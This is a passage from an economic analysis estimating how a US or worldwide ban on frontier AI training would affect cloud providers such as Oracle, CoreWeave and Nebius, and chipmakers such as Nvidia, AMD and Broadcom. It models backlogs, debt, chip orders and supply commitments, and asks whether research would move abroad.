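The companies don't publish comparable figures for unbuilt capacity, but the size of each backlog roughly indicates how much remains to be built. If contracts last about five years and the backlog equals 20 years of current revenue, most of the capacity must still be unbuilt. The table divides each company's backlog by its revenue at the latest quarterly rate, using only cloud infrastructure for Oracle and excluding Nebius's one-off gain.

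| | Oracle | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on one developer | OpenAI: about half of backlog | No customer above 35% of backlog (late 2025) | Large contracts with Microsoft and Meta |
| Customer contracts against debts and leases | Up to 5 years, against leases of 15–19 years | Loans repaid from contracts, but leases have 11 years left on average | 1–3 years, with investment recovered in 19 months |
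| Backlog in years of current revenue | 22 | 9 | 15 |
| Direct access to inference customers | Many business customers, but no frontier model of its own | Rents to AI companies such as Perplexity and Cohere | Has its own inference service |

Oracle is the most exposed of the three on these measures, followed by CoreWeave and then Nebius. Lambda and Nscale are probably more exposed than Oracle, because each depends heavily on one contract with Anthropic for capacity it hasn't delivered. SpaceXAI ranks between CoreWeave and Nebius. It has the weakest contract of the six, but it has already built most of the capacity and can serve its own models.

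Zacks reports that Nebius' inference service, Token Factory, has annualized revenue of several hundred million dollars. That is less than a sixth of the $6.4 billion in annualized revenue that Nebius gives for its whole business. The service would be useful after a ban because Nebius could run open-weight models on its own chips instead of waiting for another company to rent them.

CoreWeave is more likely than Oracle to default, even though it depends less on a single developer. Oracle could lose far more revenue than CoreWeave and still pay its lenders from its software business.

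### Would these companies fail first?

Specialist clouds would probably run into trouble before the large clouds, and it might start with their lenders. In October 2026, the yield on bonds CoreWeave sold in June rose from 9.675% to 15%, according to CNA's *CoreWeave bond rout tests market's math on AI buildout*. UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%* reports that the yield on CoreWeave's 2032 bonds passed 16% a month later. Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default for a year then cost more than $1.1 million, compared with about $300,000 for Oracle's.

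All this happened while rents were rising. CoreWeave raised its prices by 25% in July and by another 10% later in the quarter, according to IBTimes Australia. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) reports that rents for its older Ampere and Hopper chips rose by 30–50% in three months. Investors worried about how much the company still had to borrow, how long it would take to earn the money back, and whether chips might be out of date before the data centres opened. A ban could make these worries much worse on the day governments announced it, before any customer had stopped paying.

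CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, has ruled out selling more unsecured bonds at such yields before 2028. The company plans to rely on hardware partners such as Nvidia and on customers' prepayments, and it expects to receive about $9 billion of prepayments within three months. After a ban, frontier developers would be less willing to prepay for new capacity, so this funding could shrink just as loans became harder to get.

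CoreWeave would also need much less money if it stopped building, but its leases would be harder to stop. As of March, it had signed about $60 billion of data centre leases that had not yet begun. If they run for 13 years on average, they will cost about $4.6 billion a year. If CoreWeave had to pay for all these buildings but couldn't afford to fill them with chips, its adjusted EBITDA would fall from $9 billion a year, the third quarter's rate, to about $4.4 billion. Interest at the rate it expects for the fourth quarter would use up all of that, leaving nothing to repay loans.

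Oracle has also had trouble with financing. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that the investment firm Blue Owl had pulled out of funding a $10 billion data centre for OpenAI because of Oracle's spending and debt. Blue Owl told Reuters that its decision had nothing to do with Oracle's debt. S&P cut Oracle's rating in July to one notch above junk, and could cut it again if debt stays above 4.5 times EBITDA. S&P expects the ratio to peak at 4.4 by its own measure. If debt matched the forecast, an EBITDA shortfall of about 2% would push the ratio past the limit. Ranganathan reports that a lower rating could raise the interest on a $10 billion credit line and affect the terms of some leases.

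Existing contracts are the best reason to expect these companies to survive. In the earlier negotiation example, even the discounted price of $1.60 an hour is above the break-even rent of $1.45. But at about $1.30, the lowest price a supplier might accept in that example, the company could not repay its loan on time.

Some of the capacity that Nebius planned to rent from other companies in 2026 won't be ready until 2027, but ServerNews reports that its customers kept their contracts. This is weak evidence that contracts would survive a ban, because capacity was scarce and the customers had few other places to go. After a ban, they might use a missed deadline as a reason to leave.

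Another argument is that capacity would remain scarce. Brett Knoblauch, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, argues that CoreWeave could gain if political opposition slowed data-centre construction, because its existing capacity would become more valuable (Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Climbs 8% After-Hours* (2026)). A treaty that blocked chip sales could have a similar effect. But only 1.7 of CoreWeave's 4.6 contracted gigawatts are running, so it would gain on a little over a third of its planned capacity and might have to pay rent on buildings for the rest.

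The recent market shows that old chips can be rented to new users. In the summer of 2026, Oracle renewed or resold every expiring GPU contract at a price 20% higher than before, and most of those chips were at least four years old, Magouyrk said. With or without a ban, chips that outlast the loans used to buy them would give their owners a useful reserve. But frontier research helped create the shortage behind these prices, so they are weak evidence of what rents would be once that research ends.

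The 2024 fall in H100 rents is a closer parallel to what a ban would do. Rents dropped sharply as more chips became available, yet lenders still agreed to CoreWeave's $7.5 billion loan that year. Fortune (2026) reported in August that CoreWeave was renting out its older chips at prices last seen years ago, so owners who kept their chips through the slump benefited. But CoreWeave had far less debt in 2024, and demand for training was growing quickly. After a broad ban, only demand from permitted uses could raise rents again.

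Specialist clouds would also face new competition for inference customers. A broad ban would free roughly as many chips at Google and Meta as CoreWeave has in its whole active fleet, assuming CoreWeave has about 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Google and Meta could undercut CoreWeave, whose rental prices have to cover its debt as well as its running costs.

A bankruptcy wouldn't take many chips off the market. Suppose the company in the example defaulted soon after borrowing, and its lender took the H100 and rented it out at $1.12 an hour. After running costs, four years of rent would be worth about $15,000 today at a 9% interest rate, or around 60% of the loan. The lender could instead sell the chip for that amount to another cloud company. The new owner could earn 9% a year at a rent that would bankrupt a competitor still paying off the original price.

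## How would the revenue of Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom change?

A broad ban would probably cut orders for AI chips by a larger percentage than it cut the use of computing power, because buyers could take over chips freed from research instead of buying new ones. If research took a quarter of capacity, first-year orders could be about 40% lower than without the ban. Nvidia's revenue would still grow if permitted uses kept expanding at their recent pace, but it could collapse if those uses grew much more slowly.

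### Why orders can fall by more than use

Companies buy chips to make up the difference between the capacity they want and the capacity they already have:

purchases = capacity wanted next year − capacity that survives from this year

The capacity wanted is the amount customers would rent at a price high enough to pay for new chips. Suppose the world has 100 units installed, none wear out, and demand grows at close to its recent rate, so that customers want 270 units a year later. Chipmakers then sell 170 units. If a broad ban removes a quarter of demand and the rest grows as fast as before, customers want 202.5 units and chipmakers sell 102.5, or 40% fewer.

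Chipmakers lose 67.5 units of sales in this example. Developers would have bought 42.5 of them for new research. Chipmakers lose the other 25 because last year's research chips are now available to everyone else. The percentage fall is therefore:

fall in orders = research share of new sales + (chips freed ÷ new chips sold without a ban)

For the whole market, the total is 25% + 15% = 40%. The next table repeats the calculation for slower growth and for a 5% cut in demand, which is somewhat more than a narrow ban would probably cause.

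| Growth in wanted capacity | Sold without a ban | Sold after a 5% cut | Sold after a 25% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7-fold | 170 | 156.5 (−8%) | 102.5 (−40%) |
| 2-fold | 100 | 90 (−10%) | 50 (−50%) |
| 1.5-fold | 50 | 42.5 (−15%) | 12.5 (−75%) |

The same cut does more damage in a slower market because new purchases are then small compared with the chips already installed.

The annual figures also don't show how uneven sales would be within the year. If permitted uses grow 2.7-fold a year, they would take about three and a half months to fill the freed capacity. Until then, the world as a whole would need no new chips, and afterwards sales would run 25% below what they would have been without the ban. Earlier orders would smooth this out, but a chipmaker could still have one or two very bad quarters.

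Restrictions on chip research, like those in MIRI's draft treaty, would add to the loss. Suppose owners normally replace 10 of their 100 units each year because better ones come out. Without a ban, chipmakers would sell 180 units. If owners kept their old chips after a ban because no better ones appeared, sales would fall to 102.5 units, a drop of 43%.

### From capacity to dollars

Chipmakers' revenue grows more slowly than the computing power they sell, because each new generation of chips offers more of it per dollar. Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew 2.1-fold in the year to October 2026. If the computing power it sold grew 2.7-fold, the price per unit fell by about 22%. In the table, prices are assumed to keep falling at this rate, and chip revenue in the year before the ban is set at 100.

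| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| No ban | 210 | 441 |
| 5% cut in demand, then growth as before | 193 | 419 |
| 25% cut, then growth as before | 127 | 331 |
| 25% cut, growth slows to 2-fold in the second year | 127 | 195 |
| 25% cut, growth slows to 1.5-fold in the second year | 127 | 97 |
| 25% cut, growth slows to 1.5-fold immediately | 15 | 54 |

Revenue in the first year of the ban would be 40% lower than without one, but still 27% higher than in the year before. If growth resumes at the old rate, the loss settles at 25% from the second year.

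The change in growth therefore matters more than the size of the initial cut. The last row shows the case described earlier, where only inference with the leading laboratories' models keeps growing. In that case, chip revenue falls by 85% in a year because the freed capacity meets nearly all the new demand.

### The latest accounts

Nvidia depends on AI much more than AMD or Broadcom does. Nvidia reported that data centres brought in $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion revenue in the quarter to October 2026. The largest cloud and internet companies accounted for $60.1 billion of this, and specialist clouds, industrial companies and other businesses for $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

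AMD's figures come from Infobae's *AMD prevé ingresos de 17.000 millones de dólares en el cuarto trimestre* (2026), and Broadcom's come from the results it published in September (Broadcom, 2026).

| | Nvidia | AMD | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | October 2026 | September 2026 | August 2026 |
| Revenue | $115.8 billion | $13.4 billion | $29.6 billion |
| Data-centre or AI revenue | $107.6 billion (93%) | $8.5 billion (64%), including ordinary server processors | $16.7 billion (56%) |
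| Revenue forecast for the next quarter | $130 billion | $17 billion | $34.8 billion |
| Cash and short-term investments | $56.6 billion (July) | $15.8 billion | $24.0 billion |
| Debt | $33.4 billion (July) | $7.1 billion | $59.4 billion |

Nvidia also expects revenue to grow by about 75% in its next financial year, which ends in January 2028. Its forecast for the current quarter would bring this year's revenue to $424 billion, so next year's would be about $741 billion.

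### How much of Nvidia's business depends on research

Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects AI laboratories to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). If these laboratories use 60% of their chips for research, a broad ban would directly affect 15% of Nvidia's sales. Competition from the chips they no longer need for research would take another 15%, so Nvidia's orders would fall by about 30%, compared with the 40% estimated for the whole market.

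The estimate could be too low. Nvidia sells many chips through server makers and cloud companies, so it doesn't always know who will use them. Its filing for the three months to July estimates that one AI developer contributed "a meaningful amount" of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers, but gives no figure. The quarter of sales that Kress mentioned may also leave out research at Google and Meta.

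Nvidia is becoming less dependent on the laboratories because they are buying more from its competitors. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports a JPMorgan estimate that Nvidia's share of future computing deals with leading AI developers has fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. This shift hurts Nvidia even without a ban, but under a ban AMD, Broadcom and other suppliers would bear more of the loss.

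Tighter credit could reduce Nvidia's orders further. Its sales to specialist clouds, industrial companies and other businesses nearly tripled in a year. But Nvidia acknowledged in its July filing that specialist clouds and AI developers struggle to get long-term contracts and cheap loans. It has signed preliminary agreements with large investors that aim to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. If a ban made lenders pull back, some specialist clouds would have to stop buying from Nvidia even if they still had customers.

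### Unfilled orders as a cushion

Nvidia could lose some orders without losing sales, because customers want more chips than it can make. In August, Kress said that customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling next year, but that supply allowed only 70% growth. Nvidia has since found enough supply for 75% growth. If demand is still enough to double sales, orders could fall by 12.5% before Nvidia had unsold chips.

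Unmet demand would absorb the whole effect of a narrow ban. Under a broad ban, a 30% fall in orders would reduce sales by 20%. Nvidia made a similar argument in November, when the US government introduced new export controls on chips for China. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, expected strong results anyway because demand far exceeded supply.

Unmet demand may protect Nvidia's revenue less than these forecasts suggest. Customers often order more chips than they need during a shortage, in case they receive only some of them, and they can drop the extra orders once chips are easier to get. Frontier research also causes part of the shortage, so a ban would reduce unmet demand just when Nvidia needed it to replace lost sales.

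### When lost orders become losses

Nvidia has to order memory and factory capacity long before it sells the finished chips. Its supply commitments grew from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. The latest increase was mainly for memory. Memory already accounted for up to $160 billion of the commitments in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*.

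| Financial year | Supply commitments |
|---|---|
| Rest of the year to January 2027 | $69 billion |
| Year to January 2028 | $203 billion |
| Year to January 2029 | $92 billion |
| Later | $26 billion |

Nvidia has in effect already ordered everything it needs for next year. It expects a gross margin of 72–73%, so producing goods that sell for $741 billion should cost about $204 billion, almost the same as the $203 billion it has committed to spend. If a broad ban reduced data-centre sales by 30%, Nvidia would lose about $207 billion of revenue and have $57 billion of components it didn't need that year.

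Nvidia might not lose the whole $57 billion. It says in its filing that it can sometimes cancel, reschedule or change an agreement before it places a firm order, though this may cost extra. It could also use some of the parts a year later if demand recovered. Memory might be fairly easy to sell at first, since Nvidia will pay about a fifth less than other large customers for high-bandwidth memory in 2027, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market*. But memory prices would probably drop after a ban, and Nvidia's suppliers might not allow it to resell their products.

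The same article cites a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senior managers in August that he was worried about how much memory and chip production the company had agreed to buy. He was worried because large clouds were turning to other accelerators, but a fall in demand after a ban would also leave Nvidia committed to more supply than it could sell. Realtid's *Nvidias dolda miljardrisk* reports that Nvidia's auditor treats inventory and purchase commitments as one of the hardest parts of the accounts to judge, because their value depends on management's forecasts of demand.

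A loss of $57 billion would be less than Nvidia's net income of $65.3 billion in the latest quarter. Nvidia would lose much more in profit from lost sales. At a 72.5% gross margin, losing $207 billion of sales would reduce gross profit by about $150 billion. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter, mostly by buying back shares. Suspending these payments for six months would save enough to pay for the surplus components.

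Customers' unpaid bills are another risk. Nvidia has given some financially strong customers longer to pay, and Realtid reports that the amount Nvidia's largest debtors owe it grew from $21.5 billion to $44.1 billion in six months. If one of them failed after a ban, Nvidia could lose money on chips it had already delivered.

### Guarantees to OpenAI's landlord and specialist clouds

Nvidia has also guaranteed some of its customers' payments. Its maximum exposure is $118 billion, of which $105 billion is for a data centre campus in Ohio that SB Energy is building for OpenAI. If OpenAI defaults, Nvidia must cover certain parts of the rent and power bills. The guarantee takes effect one building at a time, beginning in the year to January 2029, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026). The guarantee for each building then shrinks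 as OpenAI pays rent over 20 years. Nvidia hasn't had to pay anything on its guarantees so far.

If a ban came in 2027 and SB Energy stopped building, Nvidia would probably owe nothing under the Ohio guarantee, but it would lose the chip sales. TecnoAndroid's *NVIDIA, garanzie da 100 miliardi per il mega campus di OpenAI* puts these at €140–185 billion (roughly $150–200 billion) for each generation of chips.

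A ban in the 2030s would be more dangerous for Nvidia, because the guarantee would then cover finished buildings. If OpenAI defaulted soon after all nine opened, Nvidia might have to pay up to about $5 billion a year, assuming the $105 billion was spread evenly over the leases. Rent from a new tenant could reduce those payments.

Nvidia's agreements with specialist clouds, worth up to $32 billion, would cost it money sooner. The cloud company buys Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia promises to rent any capacity that the company can't rent to others at a better price. If Nvidia guarantees $1.50 an hour and the market rent is $2, the cloud company rents to someone else and may share some of the revenue with Nvidia. If the market rent falls to $1.12, Nvidia has to rent the capacity itself at $1.50, which is 38 cents above the market price. Nvidia would therefore have to pay more while its chip sales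 were falling.

The sums are manageable for Nvidia. Such agreements typically last six years, so the maximum would be a little over $5 billion a year. Libnanews reports that Nvidia can reduce or cancel some commitments if a cloud company fails to get financing or put the equipment into service.

Nvidia has also agreed to rent computing power and data centre space itself. These commitments rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the latest quarter, ABC Color reports. Nvidia uses the capacity for chip design, self-driving software and its own AI models, so a broad ban would leave it with some idle capacity too.

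### Would Nvidia cut its prices?

Nvidia could try to keep up its chip sales by cutting prices. In the earlier example, a specialist cloud rents out an H100 for $2 an hour and spends 60 cents of that on running it, which leaves $1.40 to pay for the chip. If the rent falls 25% to $1.50, only 90 cents is left. The price of a new chip would then have to fall 36% for a buyer to earn the same return.

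With an elasticity of 1, a 25% drop in rents would be just enough for customers to want all 270 units again. Nvidia would then choose between selling 102.5 units at the old price and 170 at the lower one. Suppose each unit sells for $1 before the ban and costs 25 cents to make, which gives a margin close to Nvidia's current one.

| | Sell 102.5 at the old price | Sell 170 at 36% less |
|---|---|---|
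| Revenue | $102.50 | $109 |
| Profit if Nvidia can avoid buying the surplus parts | $77 | $67 |
| Profit if it must pay for all the parts anyway | $60 | $67 |

Nvidia would do better to cut its prices than to keep them, but only if it couldn't cancel its orders for parts. Its large supply commitments therefore make a price cut more likely. A cut would limit the fall in Nvidia's revenue but pass part of the loss to cloud providers, whose existing chips would have to compete with cheaper new ones.

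### AMD

AMD's accelerator business relies on fewer customers than Nvidia's. AMD has begun shipping its first complete AI racks, whose early users include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)* notes that much of AMD's growth depends on a small group of buyers, and that AMD has given some of the biggest buyers the right to receive its shares.

AMD was due to start delivering one gigawatt of MI450 chips to OpenAI in the second half of 2026, according to DonanımHaber's *AMD'den tarihi çeyrek*. If 60% of the $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre goes on servers, this first delivery would be worth about $23 billion. Anthropic expects to pay AMD $20 billion or more, and the two deals together would be worth more than three times AMD's revenue in the latest quarter.

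AMD has also promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to DonanımHaber's *AMD'nin veri merkezi gelirleri ikiye katlandı, hisseleri yükseldi*. If a ban weakened Anthropic, AMD could therefore lose part of that investment as well as future chip orders.

AMD's other products would soften the loss. Its data-centre revenue includes ordinary server processors, whose sales it expects to double in 2027, partly because AI agents use them heavily. A broad ban would leave existing agents running, so much of this demand would survive, though limits on serving models would threaten it. AMD also earned $3.7 billion in the quarter from chips for PCs and games, which a ban would barely affect.

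But AMD will soon have less of this protection, because it expects data centres to bring in more than 80% of its revenue in 2027. Its free cash flow was only $0.6 billion in the latest quarter, but it has far more cash than debt, so losing a year of accelerator sales is unlikely to threaten its survival.

### Broadcom

Of the three, Broadcom depends most on frontier developers. MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* records six core customers for its AI chips, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Custom accelerators such as Google's TPUs make up 73% of its AI revenue, or about $12 billion in the quarter to August, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Networking equipment accounts for the rest.

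Custom chips are harder than Nvidia's to sell to another customer. If OpenAI no longer wanted the accelerator that Broadcom builds to its design, no other company would have software ready for it, whereas Nvidia could offer its chips to thousands of other customers. Nvidia's CFO, Colette Kress, makes this point to investors when she calls the company's platform "fungible and durable".

Some of Broadcom's chips are better suited to inference, though, which a ban would permit. According to TIKR, Broadcom's chief executive told investors that OpenAI's first accelerator, Jalapeno, runs inference at less than half the cost of a GPU. Broadcom is also shipping a TPU called v8i to Google, while the Taiwanese company MediaTek works on the v8t. If the "i" stands for inference and the "t" for training, a ban would hurt MediaTek's version more.

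Broadcom planned to provide Anthropic with more than one gigawatt of TPU capacity in 2026. Its $161 billion of leases with Anthropic give it strong contractual protection, but they also make it one of Anthropic's largest creditors, with up to $43 billion at risk under its guarantee to the lenders.

Broadcom could absorb a moderate loss. It generated $13.7 billion of free cash flow in the quarter and paid $0.8 billion in interest. Its software business brought in $8.8 billion of revenue, almost none of which depends on frontier training. If Broadcom had to pay the full $43 billion at once, it would need to borrow, because it had only $24 billion in cash.

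### What earlier shocks suggest

In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with earlier export rules. The company first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, but recorded $4.5 billion because it could reuse some materials.

The figures in Nvidia's July 2026 filing imply that revenue from customers based in China fell from $9.7 billion to $4.0 billion in one quarter. The drop equalled 13% of Nvidia's total revenue, but strong demand elsewhere more than made up for it. Total revenue rose from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion that quarter, and to $57.0 billion in the next.

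This supports the idea that unfilled orders can absorb a shock, but it doesn't show what happens when old chips come back onto the market. Chinese companies kept their chips, so Nvidia's other customers had no extra used chips to choose from, whereas a broad ban would release millions of them.

The H20 charge is also a rough guide to how much surplus components could cost. Realtid reports that Nvidia's supply commitments were just under $30 billion at the time, so the charge equalled about 15% of them. The same share of today's $390 billion in commitments would be about $58 billion, close to the $57 billion of surplus components estimated for a broad ban. However, Nvidia made the H20 for a single market, while it can use much of its current supply in products for many customers.

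The collapses in cryptocurrency mining are a closer parallel. Miners bought Nvidia's gaming cards to do the calculations that earn new coins. When coin prices fell in 2018, miners stopped buying cards and sold their used ones to gamers, while shops were left with unsold stock. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell 46%, from $1.76 billion in the quarter to October 2018 to $0.95 billion in the next. Yet in the quarter to April 2018, Nvidia had attributed only $289 million of sales, or 9% of its revenue, to cards made for mining.

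The order model predicts this kind of fall. New sales in a single quarter are small compared with the number of cards in use, so even a modest number of used cards can replace a large share of those sales. A year later, once shops had sold their surplus, gaming revenue was back to $1.66 billion, 6% below its earlier level.

Nvidia may also have sold far more cards to miners than it realised or disclosed. Shareholders are still suing the company, claiming it misled them about how much demand came from mining and how many unsold cards its distributors held. In March 2026, a federal court allowed them to sue as a group. The dispute is a reason to treat any chipmaker's estimate of how much revenue depends on frontier research cautiously, since Nvidia again sells mainly through other companies.

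A second collapse followed in 2022. In September, the cryptocurrency Ethereum switched to a method that didn't need mining, and demand for PCs weakened after the pandemic. Nvidia's gaming revenue fell by 57% in two quarters, from $3.62 billion to $1.57 billion, and the company recorded about $2 billion of charges for surplus inventory. Total revenue fell by only 28%, because data centres had become a large part of the business.

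Nvidia has much less protection of this kind today. Data centres now bring in 93% of its revenue, so no other part of the business could make up for a slump in AI. In January 2023, its supply commitments were $4.9 billion, less than a fifth of that year's revenue. They now equal more than four-fifths of a year's revenue at the latest quarterly rate, although part of the increase comes from a wider definition of these commitments.

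### Revenue under each kind of ban

The final estimates assume that a worldwide ban begins in early 2027 and that chipmakers don't cut their prices. Sales that move to countries outside a ban would change the totals. The other assumptions are:

- **Without a ban:** Nvidia's revenue grows by 75% to $741 billion, with 93% from data centres. AMD's grows by 80% from about $52 billion in 2026 to $94 billion, including $45 billion from accelerators. Broadcom's AI revenue doubles from the $58 billion it forecasts for 2026, and its other revenue stays at $52 billion. AMD's accelerator figure and Broadcom's growth rate are guesses.
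- **Customers:** Frontier laboratories buy a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre products and 60% of AMD's accelerators, and use 60% of these for research. Broadcom sells half of its AI products to Google, where 35% of use is frontier research, and the rest to other developers, where the share is 60%.
- **Narrow ban:** Final training runs take 12% of research compute, and developers don't use the freed chips for smaller models. Orders for AI chips fall by 4% at Nvidia, 6% at AMD and 7% at Broadcom.
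- **Broad ban:** Research stops and permitted uses grow 2.7-fold. Orders fall by 30%, 51% and 62%.
- **Serving limits:** Half of inference with frontier models stops too. Orders fall by 41%, 69% and 84%.

Nvidia's higher figures include the cushion from unfilled orders.

| Revenue in 2027 | Nvidia | AMD | Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a ban | $741 billion | $94 billion | $168 billion |
| Narrow ban | $713–741 billion | $91 billion | $160 billion |
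| Broad ban | $534–603 billion | $71 billion | $96 billion |
| Broad ban with serving limits | $458–516 billion | $63 billion | $71 billion |
| Broad ban, permitted uses grow only 1.5-fold | $102 billion | $52 billion | $61 billion |

Nvidia would lose the most money under a broad ban, but Broadcom would lose the largest share of its revenue, 43%. Of the three, only Broadcom would see its revenue fall below its 2026 level, which should be about $106 billion. Its contracts could reduce the loss. If Anthropic accounted for a quarter of Broadcom's AI sales and took everything it had ordered, Broadcom would keep about $22 billion of the $72 billion it would otherwise lose.

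Only the scenario in the last row would put serious pressure on Nvidia's finances. Nvidia would have $102 billion of revenue in a year to cover $203 billion of supply commitments and about $44 billion of operating expenses, leaving it $145 billion short. Its cash, short-term investments and publicly traded shares came to about $99 billion in July, so it would have to borrow or negotiate with its suppliers, much as the gas pipelines did.

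A large price cut could greatly reduce the shortfall. If Nvidia and its competitors sold enough chips to double world capacity, rents would fall by 44% and new chips would be worth about 37% of their old price. Nvidia's data-centre revenue would then be about $151 billion instead of $51 billion, and its shortfall would be about $45 billion, which Nvidia could cover from its savings.

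## Would a ban in one country destroy the demand or move it abroad?

If the United States alone banned frontier training, developers could try to continue it abroad. Their options would depend on whether the law covered training on US soil, training by US companies anywhere, or training on US-designed chips anywhere. Under a ban limited to US soil, developers could probably move 20–40% of the forbidden research abroad within a year. Chipmakers would keep most of their sales, but American data centres would lose tenants. Under a ban on using US-designed chips, developers could move very little, and chipmakers and data centre owners would both lose about as much as under a worldwide ban.

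The table shows the estimated first-year effects of a broad ban. The estimated fall in rents assumes an elasticity of 1 and no new chips, and the estimated fall in orders assumes that demand would otherwise grow 2.7-fold.

| The ban covers | Fall in US rents per chip | Fall in chip orders | Who keeps or gains revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on US soil | 10–23% | 16–22% | Chipmakers, foreign landlords, overseas sites of US clouds |
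| Training by US companies anywhere | up to 25% | up to 40% | Suppliers of foreign developers, including US chipmakers |
| Training on US-designed chips anywhere | about 25% | about 40% | Chinese chipmakers, on a small scale |

### How much research could leave the United States

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. If computing for frontier research is distributed the same way, about 2.7 million of the roughly 3.6 million H100-equivalents that a broad ban would free are in the United States. That is 1.6 times OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025.

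Other countries, excluding China, had far less capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, they had 10% of the world total, or 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) assumes a larger share, with partner countries getting a quarter of the US chips that don't go to China. That would give them about 3.4 million H100-equivalents.

The chips abroad already have users, but many of those users could swap chips with the developers. A company in Frankfurt could run its chatbot on idle chips in Texas, which would free chips in Germany for research. This wouldn't work for customers that need a data centre in their own region. If a third of the foreign capacity could be swapped this way, which is a guess, developers would get 0.5–1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 20–40% of what they had lost.

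The research that couldn't move would then amount to 10–14% of world capacity, and rents would fall by about the same percentage. US cloud providers would do worse if foreign customers couldn't or wouldn't use American chips. Research uses about 2.7 million of the 12 million H100-equivalents in the country, so US rents could fall by up to 23%. Rents abroad would probably rise. Carmen Li, founder of the data company Silicon Data, told S&P Global (2025) that cloud prices in the region rose after China lost access to H100s, because customers were competing for fewer chips.

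To move more than this, developers would need new buildings. At 900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 2.7 million H100-equivalents need about 3 gigawatts of capacity, which would cost about $114 billion to build and equip at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. If developers shipped their existing servers abroad and servers make up 60% of the cost, they would still need about $46 billion for buildings and power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a satellite-image study of a Chinese data centre, finds that its buildings took about two years from the start of the shell to full operation. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that US projects move faster than those in most other countries, although Gulf states are offering developers energy and capital.

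Chinese developers have already moved some training abroad, setting up large overseas operations after the US last tightened its chip restrictions in 2024. Rented foreign capacity now provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. ServerNews cites an Institute for Progress estimate of about 1 million H100-equivalents this year. American developers have more money and could move faster, but they would need almost three times as much capacity and would compete for many of the same sites.

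The US government could also slow the move abroad by refusing export licences. Since 19 November 2026, companies have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved companies are involved. The licences granted so far are small. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips to G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, 35,000 chips would replace only 3% of the research capacity in the US.

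The large clouds would have an advantage over other American companies that rent out computing capacity because they already run data centres in many countries. Amazon could move a developer from Virginia to its own site in Japan and keep collecting rent. The licence rule for the five countries also exempts buyers whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the transaction. SpaceXAI has no such fallback for its Colossus sites around Memphis. Oracle has data centres abroad, but it would still owe rent on the Texas site where OpenAI trains.

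A narrow ban on US soil would be much easier to avoid. Final training runs use about 2–3% of world capacity, or 320,000–480,000 H100-equivalents. Developers could probably obtain more than that abroad through swaps, and they could keep all their experiments at home. They would have difficulty finding enough chips in one place, since a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs about 290,000 H100s on a fast network. Once a large enough site opened abroad, suppliers as a group would lose almost nothing.

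Developers might not move if they expected the ban to be short. Keep the Future Human gives an example in which the US would press other countries to follow and might lift its own pause if they refused. Even if a developer began building abroad on the first day, the ban could end before the site opened.

### A ban on US companies

The five leading laboratories all belong to American companies. A ban that applied to them wherever they operated would at first remove as much demand as a worldwide ban, because they couldn't avoid it by moving their chips abroad.

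Foreign developers could take over some of the freed capacity, but most of them are small. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in a year, while OpenAI may spend around $25 billion in 2026. Replacing OpenAI's research spending alone would take more than a hundred companies the size of Z.ai.

Chinese developers together could take up a larger share. The Institute for Progress expected the capacity they rent abroad to grow from 1 million to 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, an increase equal to half the capacity a broad ban would free. But the November rule also requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that rents Chinese companies more than a modest amount of computing power, so the US has restricted the customers most likely to replace its own developers.

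Which other companies gained would depend on whether the law covered cloud providers as well as AI developers. If it covered only developers, Microsoft could take the chips that OpenAI gave up and rent them to a French or Japanese laboratory. If it covered both, foreign developers would have to use companies such as Nebius in Amsterdam or Nscale in London, and could not use most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

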